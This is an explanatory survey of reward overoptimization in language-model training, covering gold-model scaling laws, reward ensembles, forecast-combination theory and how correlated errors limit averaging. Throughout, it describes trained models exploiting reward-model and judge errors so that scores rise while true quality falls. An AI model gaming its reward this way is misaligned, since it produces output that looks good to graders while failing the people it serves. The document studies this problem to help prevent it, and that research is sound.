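# When Averaging Imperfect Reward Signals Reduces Overoptimization

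## Reward signals, overoptimization and three views on averaging

A reward signal is any score that developers use to train an AI model or to choose among its outputs. For a language model, which produces text in answer to a prompt, the score may come from a second model trained on human judgments (a reward model), another language model instructed to grade answers (a judge), a written list of criteria (a rubric), or a program that checks the answer. The target quality, q, is what people care about, such as whether a summary is faithful or medical advice is sound. Every reward signal measures q with some error, and a model trained hard enough on the score tends to exploit that error. This leads to overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while q stalls or falls.

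One proposed remedy for overoptimization is a reward ensemble, which combines several reward signals, called members, into one score in the hope that they will not all make the same mistake. The simplest way to combine them is to take their mean. How well this works depends on where the members come from, how strongly developers optimize the combined score, and whether the members measure the same thing.

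### Training a reward model

Most reward models start from comparisons, not marks. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, hired people to read Reddit posts and pick the better of two summaries, and released a dataset of 64,832 such choices. They took a language model that could already summarize, added an output layer that produces a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y, and trained it to predict the choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

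P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the model to maximize the probability of the choices people made. Those choices are noisy. The hired labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, which causes a problem when combining two reward models.

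### Using the score

The plainest use is best-of-K selection: draw K candidate answers from the model and keep the one with the highest score. A larger K means more optimization pressure. To put a number on that pressure, researchers usually report the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of selected outputs has moved from the starting model's. It is the average, over the new outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. For best-of-K,

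KL ≤ log K − (K − 1)/K

with natural logarithms, so 16 candidates give at most 1.8 units, 1,000 give 5.9, and 60,000 give 10. Many papers wrote this as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, for which the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.7, however many candidates one draws. The bound is nearly exact when each possible output is so improbable that the K draws rarely repeat.

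Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the model itself, by making high-scoring outputs more likely over many training steps. Stiennon and colleagues trained on

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π is the model in training, π₀ the model it started from, and β the price of moving away. Averaged over outputs, the second term is β times the KL divergence. The penalty keeps the outputs varied, and keeps them close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned. It does not repair the score, however. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out, a KL penalty leaves the reward model's errors where they were, and it also holds the model back where the score is right.

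### Overoptimization under a gold model

Measuring overoptimization requires knowing q at every stage of optimization, and collecting that many human labels is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against one proxy at a time, by best-of-K or reinforcement learning, and scored the outputs with the gold model.

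The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for fitted coefficients that differ between the two methods, the gain in gold score followed

best-of-K: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The best-of-K curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to K = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to K = 60,000. That is better evidence for the form than a good fit to results they had already seen.

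Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score, though below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. The KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though the researchers thought this might depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-K, so KL figures from the two methods are not directly comparable.

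If the proxy were q plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking high scores would pick some noise along with the quality. q would then rise by only a fraction of the rise in score, Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(noise)), but it would always rise. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to a different kind of error. As optimization moves outputs away from the proxy's training data, patterns that held there stop holding. For example, longer answers may be better up to a point, and a proxy trained only on answers below that point will keep rewarding length beyond it.

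The experiment uses a gold model in place of a person, so it doesn't capture any difference between human labels and what people really want. Gao and colleagues also warned that correlation between their reward models might keep the results from carrying over to real settings.

### What later work has confirmed

The rise and fall has held up well in later studies. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced it with openly available models, and also ran the experiment with a quarter of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among annotators. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. These methods degrade in a similar way at high KL divergence, according to the survey *Reward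 Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, reran the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters to see how much extra data helps. The peak gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though a plain logarithm fits almost as well for the smallest proxies. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square-root term by only about 40%. This slow growth is one reason to look beyond improving a single signal.

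The pattern also appears with signals that are not classical reward models. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions, using a weak judge to apply rubrics, and graded it on a separate benchmark with both that judge and a stronger one. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used judges to train story-writing models and treated a larger judge's ratings as the gold standard. One writer's gold rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. The judge used to train that writer had itself been trained to 83.2% agreement with the gold labels. An untrained version of the judge, with 60.0% agreement, produced a writer with a lower peak but a higher rating, 542, at the same step. Accuracy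 on a fixed test set is evidently a poor guide to how a signal behaves when a model is optimized against it, which is a concern for anyone who uses that accuracy to choose or weight the signals in an average.

The curve does not always rise and then fall. Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this pattern inevitable for a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-K, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that their analysis also allows for steady improvement or immediate decline, depending on conditions. The 2026 paper also gives an example of a harmless error. A score equal to q plus a constant is wrong about every output but still ranks them all correctly. An error does damage when it is larger on the outputs that optimization favors.

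### How members can differ

The members of an ensemble can share more or less of their training. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data from the same pretrained language model and varied only the random seed of this last stage, called fine-tuning. The seed affected only the starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples. Eisenstein and colleagues also varied the seed of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each model five times per task, so that they could compare members that shared a pretraining run with members that did not.

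Members from different model families have less in common, since different developers built them with different data and methods. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used such a panel, made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to check a trained model rather than to train one. Different kinds of signal, such as a reward model, a judge with a rubric and a program that runs tests, have the least in common. In each case, the members' errors may not differ as much as their origins do.

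Independently of this distinction, the members may measure one target or different goals. If they are all noisy measures of one target, member j's score is the target q plus its own error, and disagreement is a sign that at least one member is wrong. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) instead combines a reward model for helpfulness with one for harmlessness. If those two disagree about an answer, both may be right, and their mean reflects a decision about how much of one goal to trade for the other.

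Someone can think they are in the first situation and be wrong about the target. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even with a strong grader in training, judges using the rubric rated the trained model above the original, while judges without the rubric rated it below. The rubric had left things out, so adding more graders with the same rubric would have measured the wrong quantity more precisely.

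### A common scale

Scores from two reward models are not automatically comparable. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding any constant C(x) to all of a model's scores for a prompt x does not change its predictions. Each model ends training with its own arbitrary constants.

Suppose model A scores two answers 4 and 2, and model B scores them −3 and −2. The first answer wins on the mean, 0.5 to 0, but the second wins on the minimum, −2 to −3. Adding 10 to both of B's scores doesn't change which answer B predicts is better, yet the first answer now wins on the minimum as well as the mean. An arbitrary constant in one model's scores can therefore change how the minimum ranks answers to the same prompt, but not how the mean ranks them. Eisenstein and colleagues point out the same problem with the median. Even with the mean, these constants interfere with comparing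 scores across prompts or setting a threshold.

Researchers have set the zero point in several ways. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. Wang and colleagues subtracted the score of a reference answer to the same prompt.

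The spread of the scores matters more for the mean. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained models to call software tools with a correctness score that runs from −3 to 3 and a format score that is either 0 or 1. In a plain sum, the score that varies more can dominate, whatever weights the designer intended. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning written music into programs, describes the same problem. *GDPO* standardizes each score before adding, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation within the group of answers to one prompt. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does much the same with Bradley–Terry scores for software agents, on the grounds that these scores compare answers within a task and don't measure quality across tasks. A drawback of standardizing is that a group of nearly identical answers ends up with the same spread as a group of very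 different ones. The equal-weight average is the plain mean of the members' scores once they are on a common scale.

### Three views

One view is that this simple average is hard to beat. The members' individual errors partly cancel, and research on combining forecasts suggests that weights fitted to past errors often do no better than equal weights.

The opposing view is that shared errors limit how much any average can help. If all the members score the same output too high, their mean is also too high, and a model under strong optimization pressure can still exploit the error.

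Others would keep the ensemble but replace the equal-weight average with the lowest score, an average minus a penalty for disagreement among members, or an average that gives better members more weight. Coste and colleagues observe that a mean still lets a model exploit one member that badly overrates an output, even when the other members score it accurately.

These views disagree on two questions of fact. The first is whether dissimilar signals make different mistakes or fail on the same outputs despite their different origins. The second is whether the error that remains after averaging stays small as optimization gets stronger. If the signals measure different goals, it is also unclear whether there is a single q for their average to approach.

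## The case for a simple average: what research on combining forecasts shows

Economists and statisticians have spent more than fifty years comparing simple averages of forecasts with more elaborate combinations. They have usually found that equal weights do about as well as weights fitted to the forecasters' past errors, and often better. Several forecasts of one quantity are much like several reward signals for one target, because each is off by an amount nobody knows in advance. Researchers have proposed several reasons why equal weights do so well, and some apply to rewards better than others.

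### The best weights for two forecasts

In 1969 J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best way to weight two forecasts of the same quantity. Suppose both are unbiased, meaning that neither runs too high or too low on average. Their errors, e₁ and e₂, have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and correlation ρ. With a weight w on the first forecast and 1 − w on the second, the combined error is w·e₁ + (1 − w)·e₂, and its variance is

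v(w) = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. Its lowest point is at

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / D, where D = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

and the variance there is σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) / D. The quantity D is the variance of the gap between the two forecasts.

The curve passes through σ₁² at w = 1, where the first forecast has all the weight, and through σ₂² at w = 0. Its lowest point cannot be higher than either, so the best combination is at least as accurate as the best member. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) proves this for any number of forecasts. With two, the best combination is more accurate than the better forecast unless ρ equals the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger. The worse forecast gets a positive weight when ρ is below that ratio and a negative weight when ρ is above it. The negative weight subtracts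 part of the error that both forecasts share.

Bates and Granger's example used two methods to forecast airline passenger miles for each month of 1953. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reproduces the monthly errors. The two methods had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, while a simple average of their forecasts had 150, a fifth less than the better method. In July the errors were −24 and 10, which average to −7. In March they were 18 and 24, and averaging helped little because both methods had missed in the same direction. The two methods' monthly errors have a correlation of about 0.56. The best weights in hindsight were 47% and 53%, which would have lowered the mean squared error of the combined forecast from 150.0 to 149.9.

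The best weights for combining J forecasts are Σ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the forecast errors and 1 is a column of ones. For ten forecasts, Σ contains 10 variances and 45 distinct covariances. Forecasters don't know these values beforehand, so they estimate them from past errors.

### The forecast combination puzzle

In practice, fitted weights often do worse than equal weights, even though good fitted weights should do at least as well, since equal weights are one of the options. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of fifty years of research, reports that Clemen's 1989 review of the early work already made this point. Stock and Watson named it the "forecast combination puzzle" in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set* (2004). They forecast economic growth using quarterly data from 1959 to 1999 and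 up to 73 predictors per country. Forecasts from single predictors were unstable and on average did worse than a simple benchmark that used only past growth. Combinations often beat the benchmark, and the most successful were those that, like the mean, depended least on how each forecast had recently performed.

The simple average is still competitive with newer methods. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues report that in the M4 forecasting competition, an equal-weight combination came third for yearly series, and the median of four simple models came sixth overall for point forecasts. They also cite a 2013 study of growth and unemployment forecasts in which few other ways of combining forecasts beat the simple average.

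The mean does less well in the largest comparison of this kind described here. In *Combining Forecasts*, Elliott and Liao (2025) used forecasts of US economic output from a long-running survey of professional forecasters. They formed every group of three forecasters who had answered in more than 40 of the same periods, 6,648 groups in all, and compared the mean with fitted weights. The fitted weights always won on the data used for fitting, as they must. On new data the mean won in about half of the groups, which is still surprising for a method that ignores everything known about the forecasters.

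### The price of estimating a weight

Suppose two forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.5 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Then D, the variance of the difference between the errors, is 1.275, and the best weight on the first forecast is 0.70. The combined forecast has an error variance of 0.882 with the best weight and 0.931 with equal weights, compared with 1 for the first forecast alone. Using the exact best weight instead of equal weights therefore reduces the variance by only 0.049.

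An estimated weight will be somewhat wrong, and a wrong weight raises the variance by (w − w*)²·D. A regression on T past observations gives weights that vary around w* with a variance of roughly v(w*)/(T·D), so estimation adds about v(w*)/T on average, which here is 0.882/T. With fewer than about 18 observations, this is more than the 0.049 that equal weights add, so equal weights are the better guess. At 18 observations, the standard error of the estimated weight is about 0.2, the same as the distance between the best weight and one half.

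The error added by estimating weights grows with the number of ensemble members. Elliott and Liao put it at the lowest achievable variance times (J − 1)/T, where J is the number of members and T is the number of observations, under conditions that favor regression. In the example, the gain from the best weights is 5.6% of the lowest variance. If that percentage stayed the same as the ensemble grew, fitted weights would need about 18 observations for every member after the first for the gain to offset the added error, or 72 for five members and 162 for ten. Collecting 162 observations of a quarterly forecast takes about 40 years.

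Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to error in estimating the weights. They support this explanation with a small simulation and a reanalysis of one of Stock and Watson's earlier studies. The explanation is easiest to see when the best weight is one half, because estimation can then only move the weight away from that value. Smith and Wallis also support the old advice to ignore the correlations and weight each forecast by the inverse of its mean squared error. In the example, this gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and a variance of 0.894. It achieves about three-quarters of the possible gain without estimating a correlation.

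A more recent proposal is to learn the weights from simulated data. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trains a neural network to recover the weights directly from artificial series built from two standard forecasting models in known proportions. The risk is that the simulated series do not resemble the series one wants to forecast.

### Other explanations

Claeskens and colleagues object to the usual derivation, which treats the weights as fixed numbers and then substitutes estimates. Estimated weights vary from sample to sample, and they may vary together with the forecasts. If two forecasts, y₁ and y₂, are each right on average, their combination averages the true value plus cov(w, y₁ − y₂), where w is the estimated weight on y₁. For example, if y₁ is equally likely to be 2 above or 2 below y₂, and w is 0.6 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, the combination is 0.2 too high on average. Even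 when the weights are independent of the forecasts, their variation adds var(w)·D to the variance, the same increase from estimation as before. The combination is therefore no longer guaranteed to be at least as good as its best member.

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if perfect weights gain little over equal weights, so Elliott and Liao tested whether this is true. In their survey data, the forecasters had similar error variances, and every pair had positively correlated errors. They drew random correlation tables with these features and required that none of the best weights be negative. The gain from perfect weights was under 5% in the great majority of draws. With seven forecasts and 100 observations, the loss from estimating the weights is 6%, which is larger than nearly all of the gains. With 200 observations, the loss is still larger than over 90% of them. In one set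 of simulations with seven forecasts, the mean squared error was 1.404 with perfect weights, 1.427 with equal weights, and 1.495 with weights estimated from 100 observations. When they allowed negative weights, estimated weights did better than equal ones, with errors of 1.398 and 1.469.

Changing conditions are a separate problem, because more data may not help. Stock and Watson found their results hard to explain with a theory that assumes a stable environment. A regression finds the weights that worked best on average over the past, and these may be wrong for the next forecast. If the two forecasts in the worked example swapped accuracies after someone fixed the weight at 0.70, the variance would rise to 1.078. Equal weights would still give 0.931, and the better forecast alone would now give 1. Forecasters can use only recent observations to guard against this, but that makes T smaller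 and the estimate noisier.

Liu and Vasnev propose correcting the combined forecast instead. In the airline data, its errors tended to persist, with a correlation of about 0.54 between one month's error and the next. Adding half of the last error to the next forecast lowered the mean squared error from 150 to 103, a bigger improvement than the original averaging had made. The same correction made fitted weights competitive in US survey data, though the benefit mostly disappeared when the latest known error was a year old.

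In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) argue that comparisons between fitted and equal weights are often too weak to detect a difference. They simulated two forecasts for which the best weight on the first was 0.25, fitted a weight on half of each sample, and used the other half to test whether it beat equal weights. The test detected the improvement less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000. Many findings of "no significant difference" could therefore have missed real differences. Weak tests explain ties better than they explain cases where the simple average clearly wins. Forecasters usually fit each model alone and combine the forecasts afterwards, but the paper proposes fitting the models and the weights together in one step.

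### When the simple average loses

The simple average may owe part of its reputation to the forecasts it is tested on. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, point out that researchers usually remove bad forecasts before comparing ways to combine the rest, and that professional forecasters do some filtering of their own. The remaining forecasts are all fairly good, so equal weights work well. Researchers may also say less about the simple average when it does badly.

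Qian and colleagues give an example in which one forecast comes from the correct model and the other is a constant. The best combination puts all its weight on the first. If the predictable part of the outcome varies as much as the unpredictable part, the simple average has a long-run mean squared error 25% higher than the good forecast alone. They distinguish this case, in which the aim is to match the best forecast, from cases in which a combination can beat every forecast in it. Learning to match the best of J forecasts from T observations also adds less unavoidable error, on the order of log(J)/T, compared with about J·log(1 + T/J)/T for learning the best weights when T is large.

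A simple average can also do worse than other methods when many of the forecasts are near-duplicates. Elliott and Liao simulated eight forecasts, two with unrelated errors and six that were almost copies of each other. A simple average gives the six copies three-quarters of the weight, though together they contribute little more information than one forecast. Its mean squared error was 1.735. Estimating the weights from 100 observations lowered this to 1.614. The best practical method, at 1.530, was to try averages of different subsets and keep the one that had done best.

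Reward ensembles can easily end up in either situation. A program that checks a numerical answer may be nearly perfect, and averaging its score with that of a judge that favors confident prose would make the reward less accurate. If five reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model were averaged with a single judge from another company, the five would carry five-sixths of the weight.

### From forecasts to rewards

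The estimation-error argument is much weaker when labels are as plentiful as in Stiennon and colleagues' summarization dataset. By Elliott and Liao's formula, fitting weights for five members on just 1,000 held-out observations would increase error by 0.4%. A choice between two answers carries less information than a numerical outcome, but even if each comparison were worth only a tenth of a numerical observation, the increase would be 4%. The comparisons have to be held out because a member's errors on its own training data are a poor guide to its errors elsewhere.

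For some tasks, though, labels are as scarce as economic data. With ten judges and 50 expert opinions on medical answers, the same formula gives a penalty of 18%. Fitting separate weights for each kind of prompt would split even a large dataset into small ones.

Another difference is that a forecaster eventually learns how much the economy grew, revisions aside, whereas a developer learns only which answer a labeler preferred, which is an imperfect measure of q. If labelers overrate long answers, weights fitted to their choices will favor the members that also overrate them, and more labels will make those weights more precise without correcting the bias.

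Changing conditions favor a simple average more strongly for rewards than for forecasts. A developer typically fits weights to the starting model's outputs, but training then moves the model toward other outputs, where the members' accuracies may be quite different. Fitted weights would have favored the more accurate of Raychev and colleagues' two judges, but that judge eventually produced the worse writer.

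In training, changes in the members' accuracies also depend on the weights, whereas economic conditions do not shift because a forecaster trusts one model more than another. If two members have weights of 0.70 and 0.30, each point by which the first overrates an output adds 0.70 points to the combined score, while each point by which the second does so adds 0.30. Outputs that exploit the first member's errors therefore gain more and become more common. Equal weights limit how much a model can gain by exploiting any one member's errors, though they do not stop the accuracies from changing.

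Developers could refit the weights using new labels on the current model's outputs. This would account for the change, but only the recent labels would count, so T would be small and the weights would again suffer from estimation error. A project may have tens of thousands of old comparisons but only a few hundred on its current model's outputs. Developers could also adapt Liu and Vasnev's correction by checking recent outputs against an anchor, such as known correct answers, and adjusting the combined score for the errors they find. Liu and Vasnev's results suggest that these checks would have to be frequent.

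Of the remaining explanations, the bias from random weights is avoidable. Fixing the weights before scoring new outputs removes most of the link between weights and scores, but letting the weights depend on the output being scored restores it. A developer can use one-step fitting if it trains all the reward models, but not if it buys judgments from several companies' language models. Weak comparisons are a problem for reward models too, since a few hundred test prompts may be too few to distinguish two weighting rules.

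Equal weighting also works slightly differently for rewards, because choosing a common scale for the scores already weights them. Suppose two members each measure q plus independent noise, where q has a variance of 1 and the noise variances are 1 and 1.5. Dividing each score by its standard deviation shrinks the noisier one more, so the mean of the standardized scores puts about 53% of the weight on the less noisy member.

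The largest difference between forecasts and reward signals is in how people use the numbers. People don't pick a growth forecast because it is high, so mean squared error counts overestimates and underestimates equally. But best-of-K selection and reinforcement learning favor outputs with high scores, which makes overrated outputs more likely to be selected. A low average error is therefore more reassuring about typical outputs than about the ones that optimization selects.

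### A proof for reward ensembles

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, provide a formal argument for averaging that takes optimization into account. They study reinforcement learning with the usual KL penalty, β. If training finds the exact optimum, the new model's probabilities are

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

An error in the reward therefore has an exponential effect on an output's probability. If r overrates an output by 1, the output's probability relative to an equally good output that r scores correctly is multiplied by exp(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1. If only one of five members overrates the output by 1, their mean overrates it by 0.2, and the factor falls to about 7.4.

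The theorem concerns J reward models drawn independently from the same distribution, for example from separate training runs. It assumes that the true reward and the reward models' scores all stay within fixed bounds. It also assumes that the reward models are unbiased, meaning that for every prompt and answer, the average score over all the reward models one could draw equals the true reward. Under these assumptions, as J grows, the expected true reward of a model optimized against the mean of the J reward models approaches that of a model optimized against the true reward itself. The gap shrinks at least as fast as J^(−1/2), so quadrupling J halves the bound on the gap.

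The proof has two main steps. Monteiro Paes and colleagues first show that the gap in true reward is at most

(W/β) × (standard deviation of q) × (root-mean-square error of the ensemble)

where the last two quantities are measured on the starting model's outputs. W is a limit on how many times more probable optimization can make any single output. The second step is the same arithmetic as in forecasting. When J independent errors have an average of zero, the root-mean-square error of their mean is that of one member divided by √J.

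The factor W/β grows very quickly as optimization gets stronger. If all rewards lie between −B and B, W can be as large as exp(2B/β). Take B = 1, and let both the standard deviation of q and the typical error of one member be 0.5. At β = 1 the gap is at most 1.85/√J, which is a useful guarantee for a large ensemble. At β = 0.5 it is at most 27.3/√J. Since no two rewards can differ by more than 2, this bound is uninformative until J exceeds 186. At β = 0.1 the bound is uninformative unless the ensemble has more than 10¹⁷ members. The true gap may be much smaller, since this is a worst case, but the bound is of little use under the strong optimization for which people want ensembles.

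Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran experiments on summarization and safety to measure how close best-of-K and reinforcement learning come to the largest reward gain possible at each KL divergence. They did not test ensembles. The theorem also doesn't help decide whether equal weights beat unequal ones, because it assumes that members are drawn independently from one distribution. Such members have the same expected accuracy and unrelated errors, so equal weights are best by symmetry.

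The unbiasedness assumption is the hardest to meet. It rules out any tendency the members share, such as overrating long answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work, but they describe one way it can arise even with unlimited data. If labelers compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals, the Bradley–Terry formula fits the data equally well whatever constant is added to the scores of all the refusals. That constant can change whether refusals score above or below helpful answers, whereas adding a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt would leave the ranking unchanged. They suggest collecting judgments of how much better one answer is than another, which would help set a definite scale for the scores.

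Averaging reward models from separate training runs on one dataset doesn't remove the errors they share, however many runs are added. The runs may be independent of each other once the dataset is fixed, but adding more only brings the ensemble closer to the average reward model that the dataset and training method tend to produce, which may differ from the true reward. A model optimized against the ensemble then approaches the result of optimizing that average reward model, including its mistakes.

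## The case that shared errors limit any average

Averaging a reward ensemble reduces only the errors its members do not share. How much it helps depends on how strongly their errors correlate, which nobody can work out from the scores alone.

### How correlation limits the gain

Suppose J members all measure the target q. Each member's error averages zero and has variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The variance of the mean error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by J². There are J variances of σ², and J(J − 1) covariances (counting each pair in both orders) that average ρσ², so

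v = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Rearranging gives

v = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/J

The second term shrinks toward zero as the ensemble grows. The first does not depend on J, so when ρ is positive the variance never falls below ρσ².

The mean of n independent errors would have variance σ²/n. Setting this equal to v and solving for n gives the effective number of signals, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ), which is the number of independent signals whose average would be equally accurate. Four signals with ρ = 0.5 have v = 0.625σ² and an effective number of 1.6. As more signals are added, the effective number approaches a limit of 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

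| Average correlation ρ | 4 members | 10 members | 100 members | Ceiling 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The idea comes from research on expert advice. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, asked how many independent experts would leave a decision maker with the same uncertainty as J correlated ones. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, explain that the formula above gives the answer for equally correlated experts. Clemen and Winkler called the upper bounds "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, explained the result geometrically and described what one more correlated expert adds as "usually very little".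 Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, introduced the result to machine learning and argued for training methods that make experts' opinions less dependent. A similar limit applies to votes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that if all the models' errors are equally correlated, adding models need not reduce the ensemble's chance of error to zero.

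### Reading the effective number

The ρ in the formula is the correlation between the judges' errors, not between their scores. Two accurate judges give similar scores because both follow q, and that similarity doesn't reduce the benefit of averaging.

The effective number also compares the ensemble with one of its own members, so it can rise while the ensemble gets worse. Adding unrelated noise of variance 1 to each of the four members with σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5 lowers their correlation to 0.25 and raises the effective number from 1.6 to 2.3, but it also raises the variance of the mean error from 0.625 to 0.875. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a real case in which the more independent group was less accurate. Three judges from leading companies and ten smaller open-weight judges were tested on the same 400 pairs of answers. The three were equivalent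 to 1.4 independent judges and the ten to 3.75, but the majority verdict was right 93% of the time for the three and 60% for the ten, counting ties as wrong.

The measured limit also depends on what counts as an error. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested one panel of 32 judges on three language tasks. When they marked each judge right or wrong against a single correct label, the panel was worth about two independent votes. When they compared the panel's spread of votes with the spread of human opinion, it was worth 2.3 to 3.8 human votes, which was 94–96% of what they extrapolated for an unlimited panel.

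### Shared error, individual error and disagreement

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each member's error on an output into two parts:

eⱼ = c + uⱼ

Here c is the error that all members share, and uⱼ is member j's individual error. If these parts are uncorrelated, c has variance ρσ² and each uⱼ has variance (1 − ρ)σ². The mean error is c plus the average of the individual errors, so its variance is Var(c) + Var(u)/J, which matches the two terms in the rearranged formula.

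Changing the weights does not remove an error c that every ensemble member shares. Adding c to every score adds c to any weighted average whose weights sum to 1, and also to the median and the minimum. Weights can help against an error that only some members share. When all the judges share a standard that differs from the human one, averaging more of them "converges to the miss", as *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes it.

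Disagreement among the members does not reveal the errors they share. Afrin and Shihab measure disagreement as the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean. Member j's score is q + c + uⱼ, and the mean score is q + c + ū, where ū is the average individual error. Subtracting the mean from member j's score leaves uⱼ − ū, so the shared error c drops out. Expected disagreement is (J − 1)/J times the variance of the individual errors, or 0.375σ² in the four-member example. Adding the ensemble's error variance, 0.625σ², gives σ², the error variance of one member.

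That sum reflects an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994, which *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies to forecasts by language models. For any output, the squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the members minus their disagreement. Suppose an answer deserves a 5 and two members give it 6 and 8. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, averaging 5, and their disagreement is 1, so the mean of 7 has a squared error of 4. If both members had given it 7, their disagreement would have been zero and the mean would have had the same squared error. Disagreement therefore measures how far averaging reduces the members' average squared error, but not how much error remains.

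An ensemble whose members disagree more can be safer. With four members, each with error variance σ² = 1, a shared variance of 0.9 gives an expected disagreement of 0.075 and an error variance of 0.925 for the average. A shared variance of 0.1 raises the expected disagreement to 0.675 and lowers the average's error variance to 0.325. Members can also disagree merely because Bradley–Terry scores contain arbitrary constants.

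When judges share errors, their unanimous agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have matched it 99.99% of the time.

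### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

More data from the same members cannot solve this problem. Afrin and Shihab prove it by constructing a second explanation for any set of scores. Start with the true quality q and the errors eⱼ. Choose any function h of the prompt and answer that averages zero over the possible answers to each prompt. Now suppose that quality is really q + h and that each member's error is really eⱼ − h. Every score is the same as before:

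(q + h) + (eⱼ − h) = q + eⱼ

The new errors still average zero, and the members disagree exactly as much as before. But the mean error has changed by −h, and h could be almost anything.

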